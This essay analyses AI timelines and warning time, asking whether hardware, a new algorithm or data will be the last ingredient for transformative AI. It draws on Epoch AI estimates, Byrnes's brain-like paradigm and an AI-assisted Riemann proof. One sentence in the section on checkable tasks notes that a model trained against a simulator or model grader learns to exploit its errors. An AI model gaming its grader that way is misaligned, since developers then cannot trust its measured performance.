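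AI companies still don't have enough computing hardware to serve their customers. In April 2026 Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, and that paying users were hitting limits and outages. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it counts the text that models process without separating large models from small ones. But the price of renting chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year, which also suggests that demand is outgrowing supply.

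High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is one of the tightest constraints. Epoch AI reported that all three big suppliers had effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch AI also found that four designers of AI chips used over 90% of this memory in 2025, and over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, so there is little supply to take from other industries. The most advanced processors were easier to get because the factories that make them serve a much broader market, including smartphones.

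People in the industry disagree about whether money is a tighter limit than chips. The Information, a technology news outlet, argued after a panel with executives from three cloud companies that capital had become the main bottleneck. It cited Nvidia head Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. At that price, OpenAI would need about $500 billion of new construction to go from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts, although it could rent the capacity and spread the cost over years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at how Anthropic was paying for its expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

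Money may become a bigger constraint later. OpenAI has been growing its computing about fourfold a year while the world's stock has grown threefold, so part of its growth has come from taking a larger share. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the stock and both kept growing fourfold a year, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's stock. For the stock itself to grow fourfold a year, companies would have to more than double their spending on AI hardware annually, and that spending was already approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI thought this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

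If hardware is the last missing ingredient, slower growth in physical computing would lengthen the warning time. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, with physical computing contributing a factor of about 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of 3. If physical growth fell to 1.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a 10,000-fold gap would take about six years to cross instead of four. It might take even longer, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress could slow too.

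This evidence shows only that people want to use more of today's AI than the chips can provide. They would want that even if today's methods could never produce transformative AI, so it doesn't show that hardware is the last ingredient. A better test is whether larger models trained in the same way keep closing the gap with human workers. They have done so for several years, but the gap remains. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. More training might fix that, or the models might be missing something that more hardware can't supply.

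### What a training cluster can run

Even if hardware does come last, the chips freed when training ends could make the arrival sudden. Suppose a developer trains the first sufficient system with 10²⁷ operations over 100 days. That is about twice what xAI used for Grok 4, the largest run in one of Epoch AI's summaries. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If one copy of the system needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the cluster can run about 1.2 million copies as soon as training ends. In general,

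number of copies = C / (t × r)

where C is the computing used in training, t is the length of the training run in seconds, and r is the computing per second that one copy needs. Measured against the hardware needed to run one copy, the overhang in this example is 1.2 million.

Davidson's assumptions imply even more copies. He assumed that, with 2020 algorithms, training would take 10³⁶ operations and running each copy would take 10¹⁶ per second, and he estimated that the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time anyone had trained the first. He added that developers would probably not wait that long, because with so much spare computing they could train a smaller system and run it for longer on each problem. This might cut the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, in which case the first transformative system would arrive sooner, with fewer copies.

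The number of copies depends heavily on the work they do. Epoch AI estimated how much text Nvidia's newest chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The estimate was about 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) per second for short requests and about 500 million for the very long inputs common in agentic work. At 35 tokens per second for each conversation, about the slowest speed that users find acceptable, the chips could handle about 570 million and 14 million simultaneous conversations, respectively.

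Better algorithms would allow more copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use only 6% of its computing to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The 1.2 million in the example could therefore be too high or too low by a large factor, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about a million for the objection to disappear.

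### Whether the copies make arrival sudden

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers two versions of this objection. The "deployment scaling" argument is that once developers have built one advanced system, they can make a huge number of copies with little further effort. The "train vs. test" argument is that searching for a good design probably takes much more computing than training one system, which takes much more than running it, so anyone with enough hardware for the search will also have enough to run vast numbers of copies.

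AI Impacts accepts that there may be many copies but doubts that they would cause a discontinuity. Almost every product, especially software, takes much more work to develop than to reproduce. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without suddenly changing how people listen to music, because those computers already had a slightly worse audio player. Similarly, 1.2 million copies of a new AI would mostly replace copies of the previous one.

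This describes the present fairly well. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of roughly 7 million digital workers, counting only the tasks that AI could already do. Chips are also so scarce that a developer would have to take the hardware for new copies from something else, such as paying customers or the next training run. If the new system is only a little better, total useful work then rises only a little.

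The reply fails if the new system is much better than the old one. AI Impacts concedes this, and says that copying can amplify an existing discontinuity. The size of each step depends on how often developers train new models and how wide Davidson's gap is. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and a developer trains a new frontier model every year, a 10,000-fold gap takes about four generations to cross, so each generation is fairly close to the one it replaces. If the gap is only tenfold, the low end of Davidson's range, a single generation crosses it, and the new copies would replace systems that could do only a fifth of the work.

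It can also fail when the improvement is small, if the old system needed people to supervise it. Suppose each copy takes up 5% of a person's working time because it gets stuck on one step in twenty. A company with 2,000 supervisors can then keep only 40,000 copies busy, even if it has the hardware for 1.2 million. If a slightly better version can do that last step, the company no longer needs the supervisors, and the number of working copies can rise thirtyfold in the time it takes to install the new version. Davidson gave a related reason to expect a narrow gap. If it is hard to automate part of a job without reorganising the rest, AI may become able to do much of the economy's work only shortly before it can do all of it.

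The old system also has to be in use for the new one to replace it. Regulators might have kept it out of hospitals and banks, or the developer might have reserved it for internal research. In that case, the new copies would take over work that people had been doing.

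## The case that a new algorithm will be last

People who expect an algorithm to be the last ingredient think that today's methods lack something that more chips cannot supply. Developers will keep filling data centres in the meantime, so whoever finds the missing idea will have plenty of everything else. Nick Bostrom suggested that in this situation one last key insight could make progress very easy. AI Impacts discusses a related argument, called "one algorithm", that if general intelligence comes from a single algorithm, researchers may go from having very little of it to most of it in one step.

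Bostrom also gave a rough formula for how fast AI would improve:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The speed of AI progress can be modelled as optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, divided by recalcitrance, how hard the AI is to improve. Many recent forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on optimisation power multiplying as AI systems take over AI research. A key insight would instead reduce recalcitrance. If it made AI a hundred times easier to improve, the same researchers would make progress a hundred times faster without any help from AI.

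### The brain as evidence

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, made the most detailed recent case for a missing algorithm. He believes that language models will never be able to do some things that people can do, such as founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no outside help. Groups of people manage this, so some algorithm can do it. He expects a new paradigm that learns more like the brain and needs far less computing and research than language models have needed. Almost everything else in the post depends on his belief about language models, but he doesn't argue for it there.

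Byrnes's evidence that a better algorithm exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He regards the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing and picks up vision, language, movement and reasoning. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, so the design can't be very long. Humans separated from chimpanzees too recently for evolution to have added much. Yet humans, with brains that evolved for life on the savannah, went on to invent farming, computers and rockets.

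Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that can do what the cortex does. Nobody has written such a program, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

The brain proves that human-level learning is possible, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple or unfamiliar. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that neurons cannot learn in quite the way software does, so researchers could already be using the cortex's algorithm in another form without recognising it. The commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already worked out much of how the cortex works. Several quite different designs now perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind today's language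 models, but not much better. The commenter took this to mean that scale matters more than design, though it could equally mean that all these designs share a limitation.

### How little it might take

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI running at human speed would need roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would finish in about 23 days at full speed. Byrnes expects a similar time in practice, a couple of weeks on ten or more such chips.

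On these numbers, the hardware overhang would be far larger than the factor of 81 in the algorithm-last world. Byrnes expects that when the first human-level system appears, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them. Tens of thousands of groups could train one, so a government that watched only the big data centres would miss most of those groups.

The hardware guess depends on Byrnes's views about which computations the brain performs, and it may well be too low. A brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. A program that stored one byte for each would need 100 terabytes of memory, several thousand times what a gaming card has. Byrnes doesn't propose copying every connection, and a program might store the same knowledge more compactly, but nobody has shown how. Another commenter put a human lifetime of learning at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen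 times the figure above, and estimated that this much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025. A start-up could afford that, or a few thousand gaming cards, so the world would still have a large overhang even if Byrnes's guess were several thousand times too low.

More unusually, Byrnes expects that once the new paradigm does anything impressive that looks relevant to human-level AI, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. By superintelligence, he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He reads the AI 2027 scenario as needing millions of person-years to cross the same gap, which is only possible with a huge workforce of AI researchers. He expects the new paradigm to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in 0 to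 2 years. At the low end, a single training run could make that whole transition within a week.

Byrnes thinks the gap is small because most of the work comes before it. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, which contains much knowledge, but he thinks imitation makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it well past that level takes little extra work.

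Language models can already write, program and answer questions, so hardly anyone will notice a new paradigm until it does something they can't. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that would keep a brain-like system from superintelligence, such as trouble with language or with forming new concepts, would also keep it from doing anything language models can't. By the time it attracts attention, the hard problems will be solved, and developers will still be able to make it bigger, run it faster and copy it.

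The warning is therefore short partly because of when Byrnes starts counting. Specialists would see progress for years before that. But he compares the new paradigm in those years to probabilistic programming, a small field with a few good results, some enthusiastic supporters and little attention from anyone else. Supporters of many small fields expect a breakthrough, so a government could infer very little from optimism about this one.

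### Why there might be no early products

Byrnes expects few if any significant early products that would give the public warning. Until shortly before superintelligence, language models would give customers better results than the new systems. Training would be so cheap that developers would not need revenue to pay for chips. An engineer could spend a month making the next version much better instead of preparing the current one for sale. Some developers might also hold back for safety reasons, or because they thought the systems might be conscious. Even without such worries, developers would want time to study what they had built, and customers would take even longer to adopt it.

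Byrnes isn't sure that even the developers would use the system much. He allows that an early version might earn money in robotics, but otherwise he expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's, with better chips and more widespread language models.

Most of these reasons hold only if the gap is short. If it took ten years to get from the first impressive result to superintelligence, investors would want something to sell well before then. The lack of products therefore mostly follows from the estimate of 0 to 2 years and doesn't separately support it. The lack of products also fits poorly with tens of thousands of groups being able to train such a system. If the method became widely known even a few months before superintelligence, one of those groups would probably release something to attract money or attention.

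### Adding one piece to existing models

Byrnes's system starts from scratch. The last algorithm could instead be an addition to language models, and then a jump could happen for a different reason.

If developers already have every idea they need, as in the case that hardware will be last, successive models would work at the level of an intern, a junior developer, a senior developer and eventually a leading researcher. This progress might take only months, but it would be gradual and would require large data centres that governments can find and regulate.

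Suppose language models lack one crucial ability. They keep getting better at separate parts of research but can't carry out the whole process. When somebody adds the missing piece, the first complete system inherits every ability in which existing models exceed people. It has some knowledge of almost every subject, reasons much faster than a person and can process far more text at once. It might be a crude first attempt by the standards of its own paradigm, but it could still be the most capable researcher in the world. The world could then go from useful but incomplete tools to superintelligence in hours or days.

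Suppose research needs ten skills and the weakest one limits the result. A model that scores 100 on nine skills and 1 on the tenth produces work at level 1. An idea that raises the tenth skill to 50 makes the model fifty times better at research. The jump is much smaller if people can fill in for the missing skill. If a human supervisor supplies it at level 20, the team is already working at level 20, and the new idea improves the result by a factor of 2.5. The main gain would then be that the system no longer has to wait for its supervisor.

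Combining the most alarming parts of this argument and Byrnes's would be a mistake, because they apply to different systems. A system trained from scratch on a gaming card would not start with a language model's knowledge, although it might learn quickly. An improved language model would start with that knowledge but need a lot of hardware, so its developer would probably be one of a few large companies.

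### Whether new ideas start out weak

New ideas in AI usually work badly at first. For example, several papers had introduced self-attention, the transformer's central mechanism, before "Attention Is All You Need" showed in 2017 that a model could do without many of the components of earlier models. ChatGPT came five years after that.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer, are a more recent test. In 2022, users were already getting better answers by asking ordinary models to work step by step. OpenAI had a prototype reasoning model by November 2023 and released its first, o1, in September 2024. The public therefore had a weak form of the idea about two years before the first product, and reasoning improved in stages, with later versions better than o1.

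However, the prototype shows that a developer can get much more warning than everyone else. For about ten months, OpenAI had a working version that outsiders knew of only through rumours. If that version had been the last ingredient for transformative AI, OpenAI would have had ten months to prepare, while everyone else would have had to guess what was coming from the step-by-step trick. Reasoning also improved models that people were already using, so even a small gain was worth selling. A rival paradigm that started far behind language models would not offer such small gains.

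One participant in an online discussion of the missing-piece argument thought progress was usually incremental, and cited reasoning models as an example. The participant still gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough lasting around a month would take AI from well below very powerful to very powerful, and roughly another 40% that very powerful AI would emerge while an idea less than a year old was making progress much faster. These are rough guesses, but if the two cases don't overlap, they add up to about a 50% chance that very powerful AI will arrive within a year of a new idea that greatly sped up progress.

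A commenter on Byrnes's post applied the same reasoning to his scenario. Before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will train a much less efficient version on a large cluster. The commenter expected that version to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before the gaming-card version arrives. Developers would also combine the new algorithm with language models and imitation of human work, because that would give useful results sooner. A simple core doesn't imply fast development either. The commenter thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to reach today's models.

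AlphaZero may support the commenter more than it supports Byrnes. The commenter estimated from its training record that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one takes about 30 to 300 times as much computing. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, that increase would take between 2 and 3.5 years, but only if hardware is scarce. If the first version needs ten H100s, a developer could get 300 times as much computing by renting 3,000 of them. A large hardware overhang would therefore remove most of the delay the commenter expected.

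Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm might combine twenty separate innovations. Researchers could then find a few of them, get a mediocre general AI, and need many years to find the rest. A third replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone copying a modern engine part by part might have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. So even if the brain evolved gradually, people trying to copy it may not make gradual progress.

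Byrnes accepts that weak versions of the new algorithm will come first, but he expects them to be worse than language models and so to impress nobody until the work is nearly done. He compares language models to the Go programs that played fairly well before DeepMind's AlphaGo overtook them with a different approach. The first commenter replied that, on this analogy, language models would already be doing a substantial share of human work before the new paradigm passed them. The commenter added that the new paradigm would use vast amounts of computing over a year or two, far more than a small group with a few chips would have.

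### What could slow it down

Byrnes has a more general answer to people who expect a smooth path. They say that developers will use easy gains, such as larger systems, higher speeds and more copies, to make up for other weaknesses before AI reaches human level. Byrnes replies that progress must then be held back by the lack of some other ingredient that is slow to supply. Without that ingredient, the new paradigm would have to be capable of impressive things but still fall short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of anything that fits.

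He adds that researchers who get stuck could turn to about 100,000 neuroscience papers. He calls these a "neuroscience overhang" because many of their detailed findings are hard to use now but would become useful once somebody understood the brain's design in outline.

The first commenter proposed efficiency as the slow ingredient. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computing as the brain. If its efficiency then improved threefold a year, the rate some recent estimates give for language models, closing the gap would take more than six years. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argued that this rate would not apply to brain-like AI. He thinks any long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their reliance on huge amounts of data and computing, which brain-like AI would not share.

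That is a reason not to borrow the threefold rate, but it doesn't show that the first version will be efficient. Byrnes's inability to name a bottleneck isn't strong evidence of efficiency either. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so nobody is in a good position to know which parts will be hard to get right.

### How long the wait might be

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that transformative AI need not be far away even if researchers first have to invent a new paradigm, though some people conclude that it must be. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Transformers and language models appeared nine years ago, so the median estimate for the next advance of that size is nine years from now. Modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, is about sixteen years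 old, so the estimate for something equally important is another sixteen years.

Alexander's figures match a simple formula. If a years have passed since the last advance, the chance that the next one comes within t years is

P = t / (a + t)

| Chance that the advance has come | As big as language models (a = 9) | As big as deep learning (a = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
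| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander stresses the second row, arguing that even someone who is sure that language models are a dead end should give a 25% chance to a new paradigm within three to five years. Many people who believe in language models expect transformative AI at about the same time. Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will soon help them.

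The same rule gives a 25% chance that the wait for a successor to language models lasts more than 27 years, so it supports Alexander's warning against complacency better than it supports any particular date. The estimate also depends on which past advances count. Alexander's list includes reasoning in 2024, and if an advance of that size were enough, the middle estimate would be two years. In 2025, Byrnes gave a range of 5 to 25 years and said nobody really knows.

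A sceptic commenting on Byrnes's post saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm, if it has one. The commenter who priced a human lifetime of learning at $200,000 replied that cheaper hardware might bring the discovery forward. That commenter expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 within five years, so many more groups could afford to experiment at that scale. They put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at about 20% even if progress in language models stalled, because of the cheaper hardware and the general growth of AI research.

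Warning time depends more on what happens after the discovery. Alexander points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which developers have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, a leading company could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. But he also expects the new paradigm to start roughly where language models stop and to continue at the same rate. These expectations are hard to reconcile, because if developers no longer need years to scale up, a new paradigm could go through its early stages much faster than the last one did. Progress would continue at the old rate only if the new idea were closer to an extension of language models, or if something other than hardware held it back.

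### What language models still lack

Continual learning is the ability that people most often say is missing. A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that normally stay fixed after release. After that, it can get new information only from its context window, the text it can take in at once, and from any notes it has saved. A model might work at a company for a year and still begin each task remembering nothing of that year except what it reads in its notes.

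Byrnes thinks this is a lasting limit. By early 2026 he had stopped predicting that language models would plateau, and he admitted that he would not have expected them to become so capable. But he still thought they could not develop a new field of knowledge in which new ideas build on one another for years. People invented language, mathematics and science without anyone giving them training data. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models, left alone for thousands of years, would do the same.

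Developers could try to get around the problem by having, say, a million copies of a model each work for a week, then training the next model on what the copies learned. Byrnes objects that the copies would make mistakes, the next model would learn those mistakes as facts, and the errors would grow with each generation. This danger is greatest when the lessons aren't checked. If the copies ran experiments, or people reviewed their conclusions, the developer could remove many of the errors before training.

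Other supposed gaps concern judgement and breadth. In late November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) noted that people still set the research agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Epoch AI tested six leading models that month and found that none worked to the standard of an employee, which also suggests a gap. It is hard to tell from such results whether a new algorithm is needed. One is probably unnecessary for an ability that improves steadily with each new model, and more likely to be needed for an ability that stays poor while everything else improves.

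In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) repeats his main point that the learning algorithm centred on the cortex is different from language models and more powerful.

### The Riemann hypothesis

An obvious objection to any undiscovered paradigm is that somebody should have found it by now, given the billions of dollars companies have spent on AI. Byrnes conceded that breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but gave examples of inventions that people could arguably have made years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and nuclear chain reactions. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the prime numbers. Nobody had proved it despite a $1 million prize, but he thought the proof might still turn out to be fairly simple, since many proofs look elegant only after someone has discovered them.

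On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled its 17 million lines within about a day, and several independent checking programs accepted it.

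Part of Byrnes's analogy still holds after the proof. Mathematicians failed for 167 years to find a proof that existed all along, so a long failure to find a better learning algorithm doesn't show that there isn't one. But the proof is not simple, at least in its present form. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and quotes no short explanation of why it works. If the missing algorithm resembles this proof, it will be more like the commenter's twenty innovations than Byrnes's simple core.

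The proof is stronger evidence against Byrnes's expectation that language models would help find the next paradigm only in the way that Google or a programming library helps. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge started with an easier setting and steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude then made a crucial suggestion at a late stage. Claude was not an independent researcher, because the work took months of expert guidance, but language models can now contribute ideas to mathematics, which a search engine cannot do. Torres also mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

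They might still belong there in the search for a new paradigm. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that models can prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026), expects the methods to work for anything developers can definitely test, including making AI better.

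Anyone can test an idea in AI research by training a small model and measuring how well it does, but the result may not show partial progress. The proof checker Lean, by contrast, can confirm a correct step long before the whole proof is finished. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm performs badly until it is almost complete, an early version may test badly even when the researchers are on the right track. An AI searching for the algorithm would then have little to guide it. If partial versions show measurable gains, AI could find the algorithm much sooner, but people watching those measurements would also get more warning.

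The proof is also a small example of people missing a warning. Williams reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis.

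There were signs, however. OpenAI announced the first AI solution of a somewhat famous open problem exactly six months before Alpöge's release, and solved a Millennium problem in September. The August news was a weaker result on prime numbers, which Anthropic described as a by-product of asking Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had also proved that the zeta function's important zeros lie within 3/8 of the line where the hypothesis puts them, when mathematicians had long known only that they lie within 1/2. At a dinner the day before he read about the proof, someone asked Aaronson whether one was still several years away, and he answered that he was no longer sure of such things.

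If language models find the missing algorithm in the same way, the discovery could come well before the end of Byrnes's 5 to 25 years. It would also be more likely to happen inside a large company, because large companies have the best models and plenty of chips to run the result. That would change who gets the warning. The company would probably notice the first promising results and could test them at scale within weeks, while outsiders would depend on what it chose to tell them. Byrnes said in 2025 that he wasn't sure he would care if language models made the discovery, because his main concern was what would happen afterwards.

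## The case that data will be last

Language models learn nearly all their abilities from examples, so a model that is bad at something may have had too few examples of it. Byrnes doubts that a language model could found a company and run it for years, and he blames the algorithm. Someone who expects data to come last would reply that no one has recorded, decision by decision, how founders built even a few thousand companies. A model trained on such records might do quite well.

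If data is the last ingredient, chips pile up during the wait, just as they do when the algorithm is last. But outsiders may be able to watch the missing data accumulate, much as they can watch chip prices when hardware is last. That depends on which data is missing. It could be human text, training tasks with answers a computer can check, step-by-step records of expert work, or experience of the physical world. (Brain scans are data too, but only emulation needs them.)

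### When public text runs out

Researchers at Epoch AI have twice estimated when developers will run out of public text written by people. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gave an 80% chance that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032.

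The date depends on how large developers make their models. For a given amount of training compute, a model performs best when trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the text it needs grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, text use grows about 2.2-fold, and Villalobos and colleagues expected it to reach the limit in about 2028. But developers often train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on more text. With the same compute, training at five times the 20-to-1 ratio takes √5 times as much text, which brings the date forward by a year. Training at a hundred times the ratio takes ten times as much text and brings the date forward by almost three years, to 2025. Meta trained one version of Llama 3 at about ten times the ratio.

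Progress would not stop on that date. A more detailed scaling law than the one for computing alone separates the effect of model size from the effect of data:

L = L₀ + a / wˢ + b / nᵗ

Here w is the number of weights, n is the number of tokens, and researchers fit the constants to past models. Once n stops growing at 300 trillion, developers can still shrink the middle term by adding weights, but the last term stays the same. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding weights can match the gain from at most about another hundredfold increase in computing. At fivefold growth a year, an increase of that size takes from 2028 until about 2031.

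According to the later paper, the date when good text was expected to run out moved from 2024 to 2028 between the two estimates, largely because of two discoveries. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text five times larger. Models could also train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. Together these gains cover three to four years of growth in demand, without anyone writing anything new. The supply of usable data can therefore grow very suddenly if the missing ingredient was a way to use existing text.

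The estimates are for when one source of data will run out, not when developers will have enough data. If 300 trillion tokens can't produce transformative AI, the date D in the arrival formula depends on some other source.

### Tasks with checkable answers

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought that AI-generated (synthetic) data reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Three months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Because the model generates its own training data, this method uses almost no additional human text. AI has since progressed furthest in mathematics and programming, which fits the idea that a lack of good data had been holding it back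 there.

Developers then run short of tasks instead of text. A model learns from a problem only if it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 64 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of producing a solution to learn from. At a success rate of 0.01%, the chance is 0.6%, and nearly all the computing is wasted. A model that always succeeds has nothing left to learn from that problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems slightly too hard for the current model, and some of the old problems become useless each time the model improves.

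Problems whose answers a program can check are much scarcer outside mathematics and programming. No program can check whether a business plan is good, and the plan's results in the market may take years to appear. A developer can simulate the market or have another model grade the plan, but the model being trained will learn to exploit errors in the simulation or the grader.

New software for checking models' work could end a data shortage with hardly any warning. If a laboratory wrote a program that reliably judged chip designs, its models could practise on millions of designs within weeks, and outsiders might not know. But if the only reliable check is to grow cells or test a drug, the laboratory needs buildings, staff and time, so outsiders could notice the work more easily.

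### Records of expert work

Most documents show the result of a job but little of how someone did it. Scientific papers leave out the abandoned experiments, and contracts leave out the phone calls that settled their terms. These gaps could explain why leading models still fell short of employees in Epoch AI's test, but a missing algorithm or too little training could also explain it.

Spending money is probably the fastest way to end this shortage. Paying 10,000 specialists $100 an hour to record 1,000 hours of work each would cost $1 billion, about a tenth of Anthropic's recent quarterly spending on computing. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that the top laboratories spent far less on data than on computing, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Some records take time however much a developer spends, since a three-year project takes three years to record, but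 a developer can record thousands of projects at once.

Hiring 10,000 specialists in secret is hard. However, companies already store years of messages, drafts, meeting transcripts and changes to software. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would use private messages on a large scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies own the platforms. A court ruling, a merger or new terms of service could remove those obstacles in a day.

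### The written record as an overhang

Bostrom described a human-level AI that improves by reading the whole internet. Such an AI would be using up an overhang of data. He treated what a system knows, its "content", as a source of improvement separate from its algorithms and hardware, so the AI could become far more capable without any new research.

Reading the text would take little time. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's newest chips together could read 20 billion tokens a second. At that rate, they would get through 300 trillion tokens in about four hours, and a company with a tenth of them would take under two days. Training on text needs about three times as much computing as reading it, so the company might need five days to learn from all of it. Outsiders would see no slow build-up, because the text already exists.

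The objection that such an AI would already have done most of this reading has proved right about public text. Developers trained language models on large parts of the web when the models could barely write a coherent page. Readers of *Superintelligence 6* also pointed out that AI can use up such a stock only once, and that fast reading gives theoretical knowledge, while much real skill comes from practice and setbacks. Today's models can explain in detail how to load a washing machine, but they are less able to control a robot that loads one.

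Part of Bostrom's argument still holds, because models learn much less efficiently than children do. A child might hear 100 million words before the age of 13. The public stock of text is equivalent to about 240 trillion words, or 2.4 million times as many. An algorithm that learned from text as efficiently as a child does might learn a lot from pages that existing models have already been trained on. In that case, however, the last ingredient would be the algorithm, with data as the overhang.

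### ImageNet and AlphaFold

In AI's history, data has sometimes arrived late and has sometimes existed for decades before the algorithm that could use it. ImageNet is the usual example of data arriving late. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released this collection of labelled photographs in 2009, and from 2010 they ran a yearly contest in which programs had to sort images into 1,000 categories. The best program's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton cut it to about 15%. That drop equalled roughly four years of progress at the previous year's rate, although a single year is a poor guide to the earlier trend.

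Their program, AlexNet, was the same type of neural network that Yann LeCun had trained in 1989, using a method popularised in 1986. AlexNet was much larger, with 60 million weights, and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics processors. A network that size would have tended to memorise a few thousand images, and training it on ordinary processors would have been very slow.

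It is hard to say which ingredient came last. *How small is big enough* (Souza, 2025) argues that a shortage of computing power had to ease first, and that open labelled datasets then allowed researchers to realise and extend ideas from the previous fifty years. But suitable graphics processors and ImageNet were both available by about 2010. The old method also needed some new techniques. AlexNet used dropout, for example, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it memorises less.

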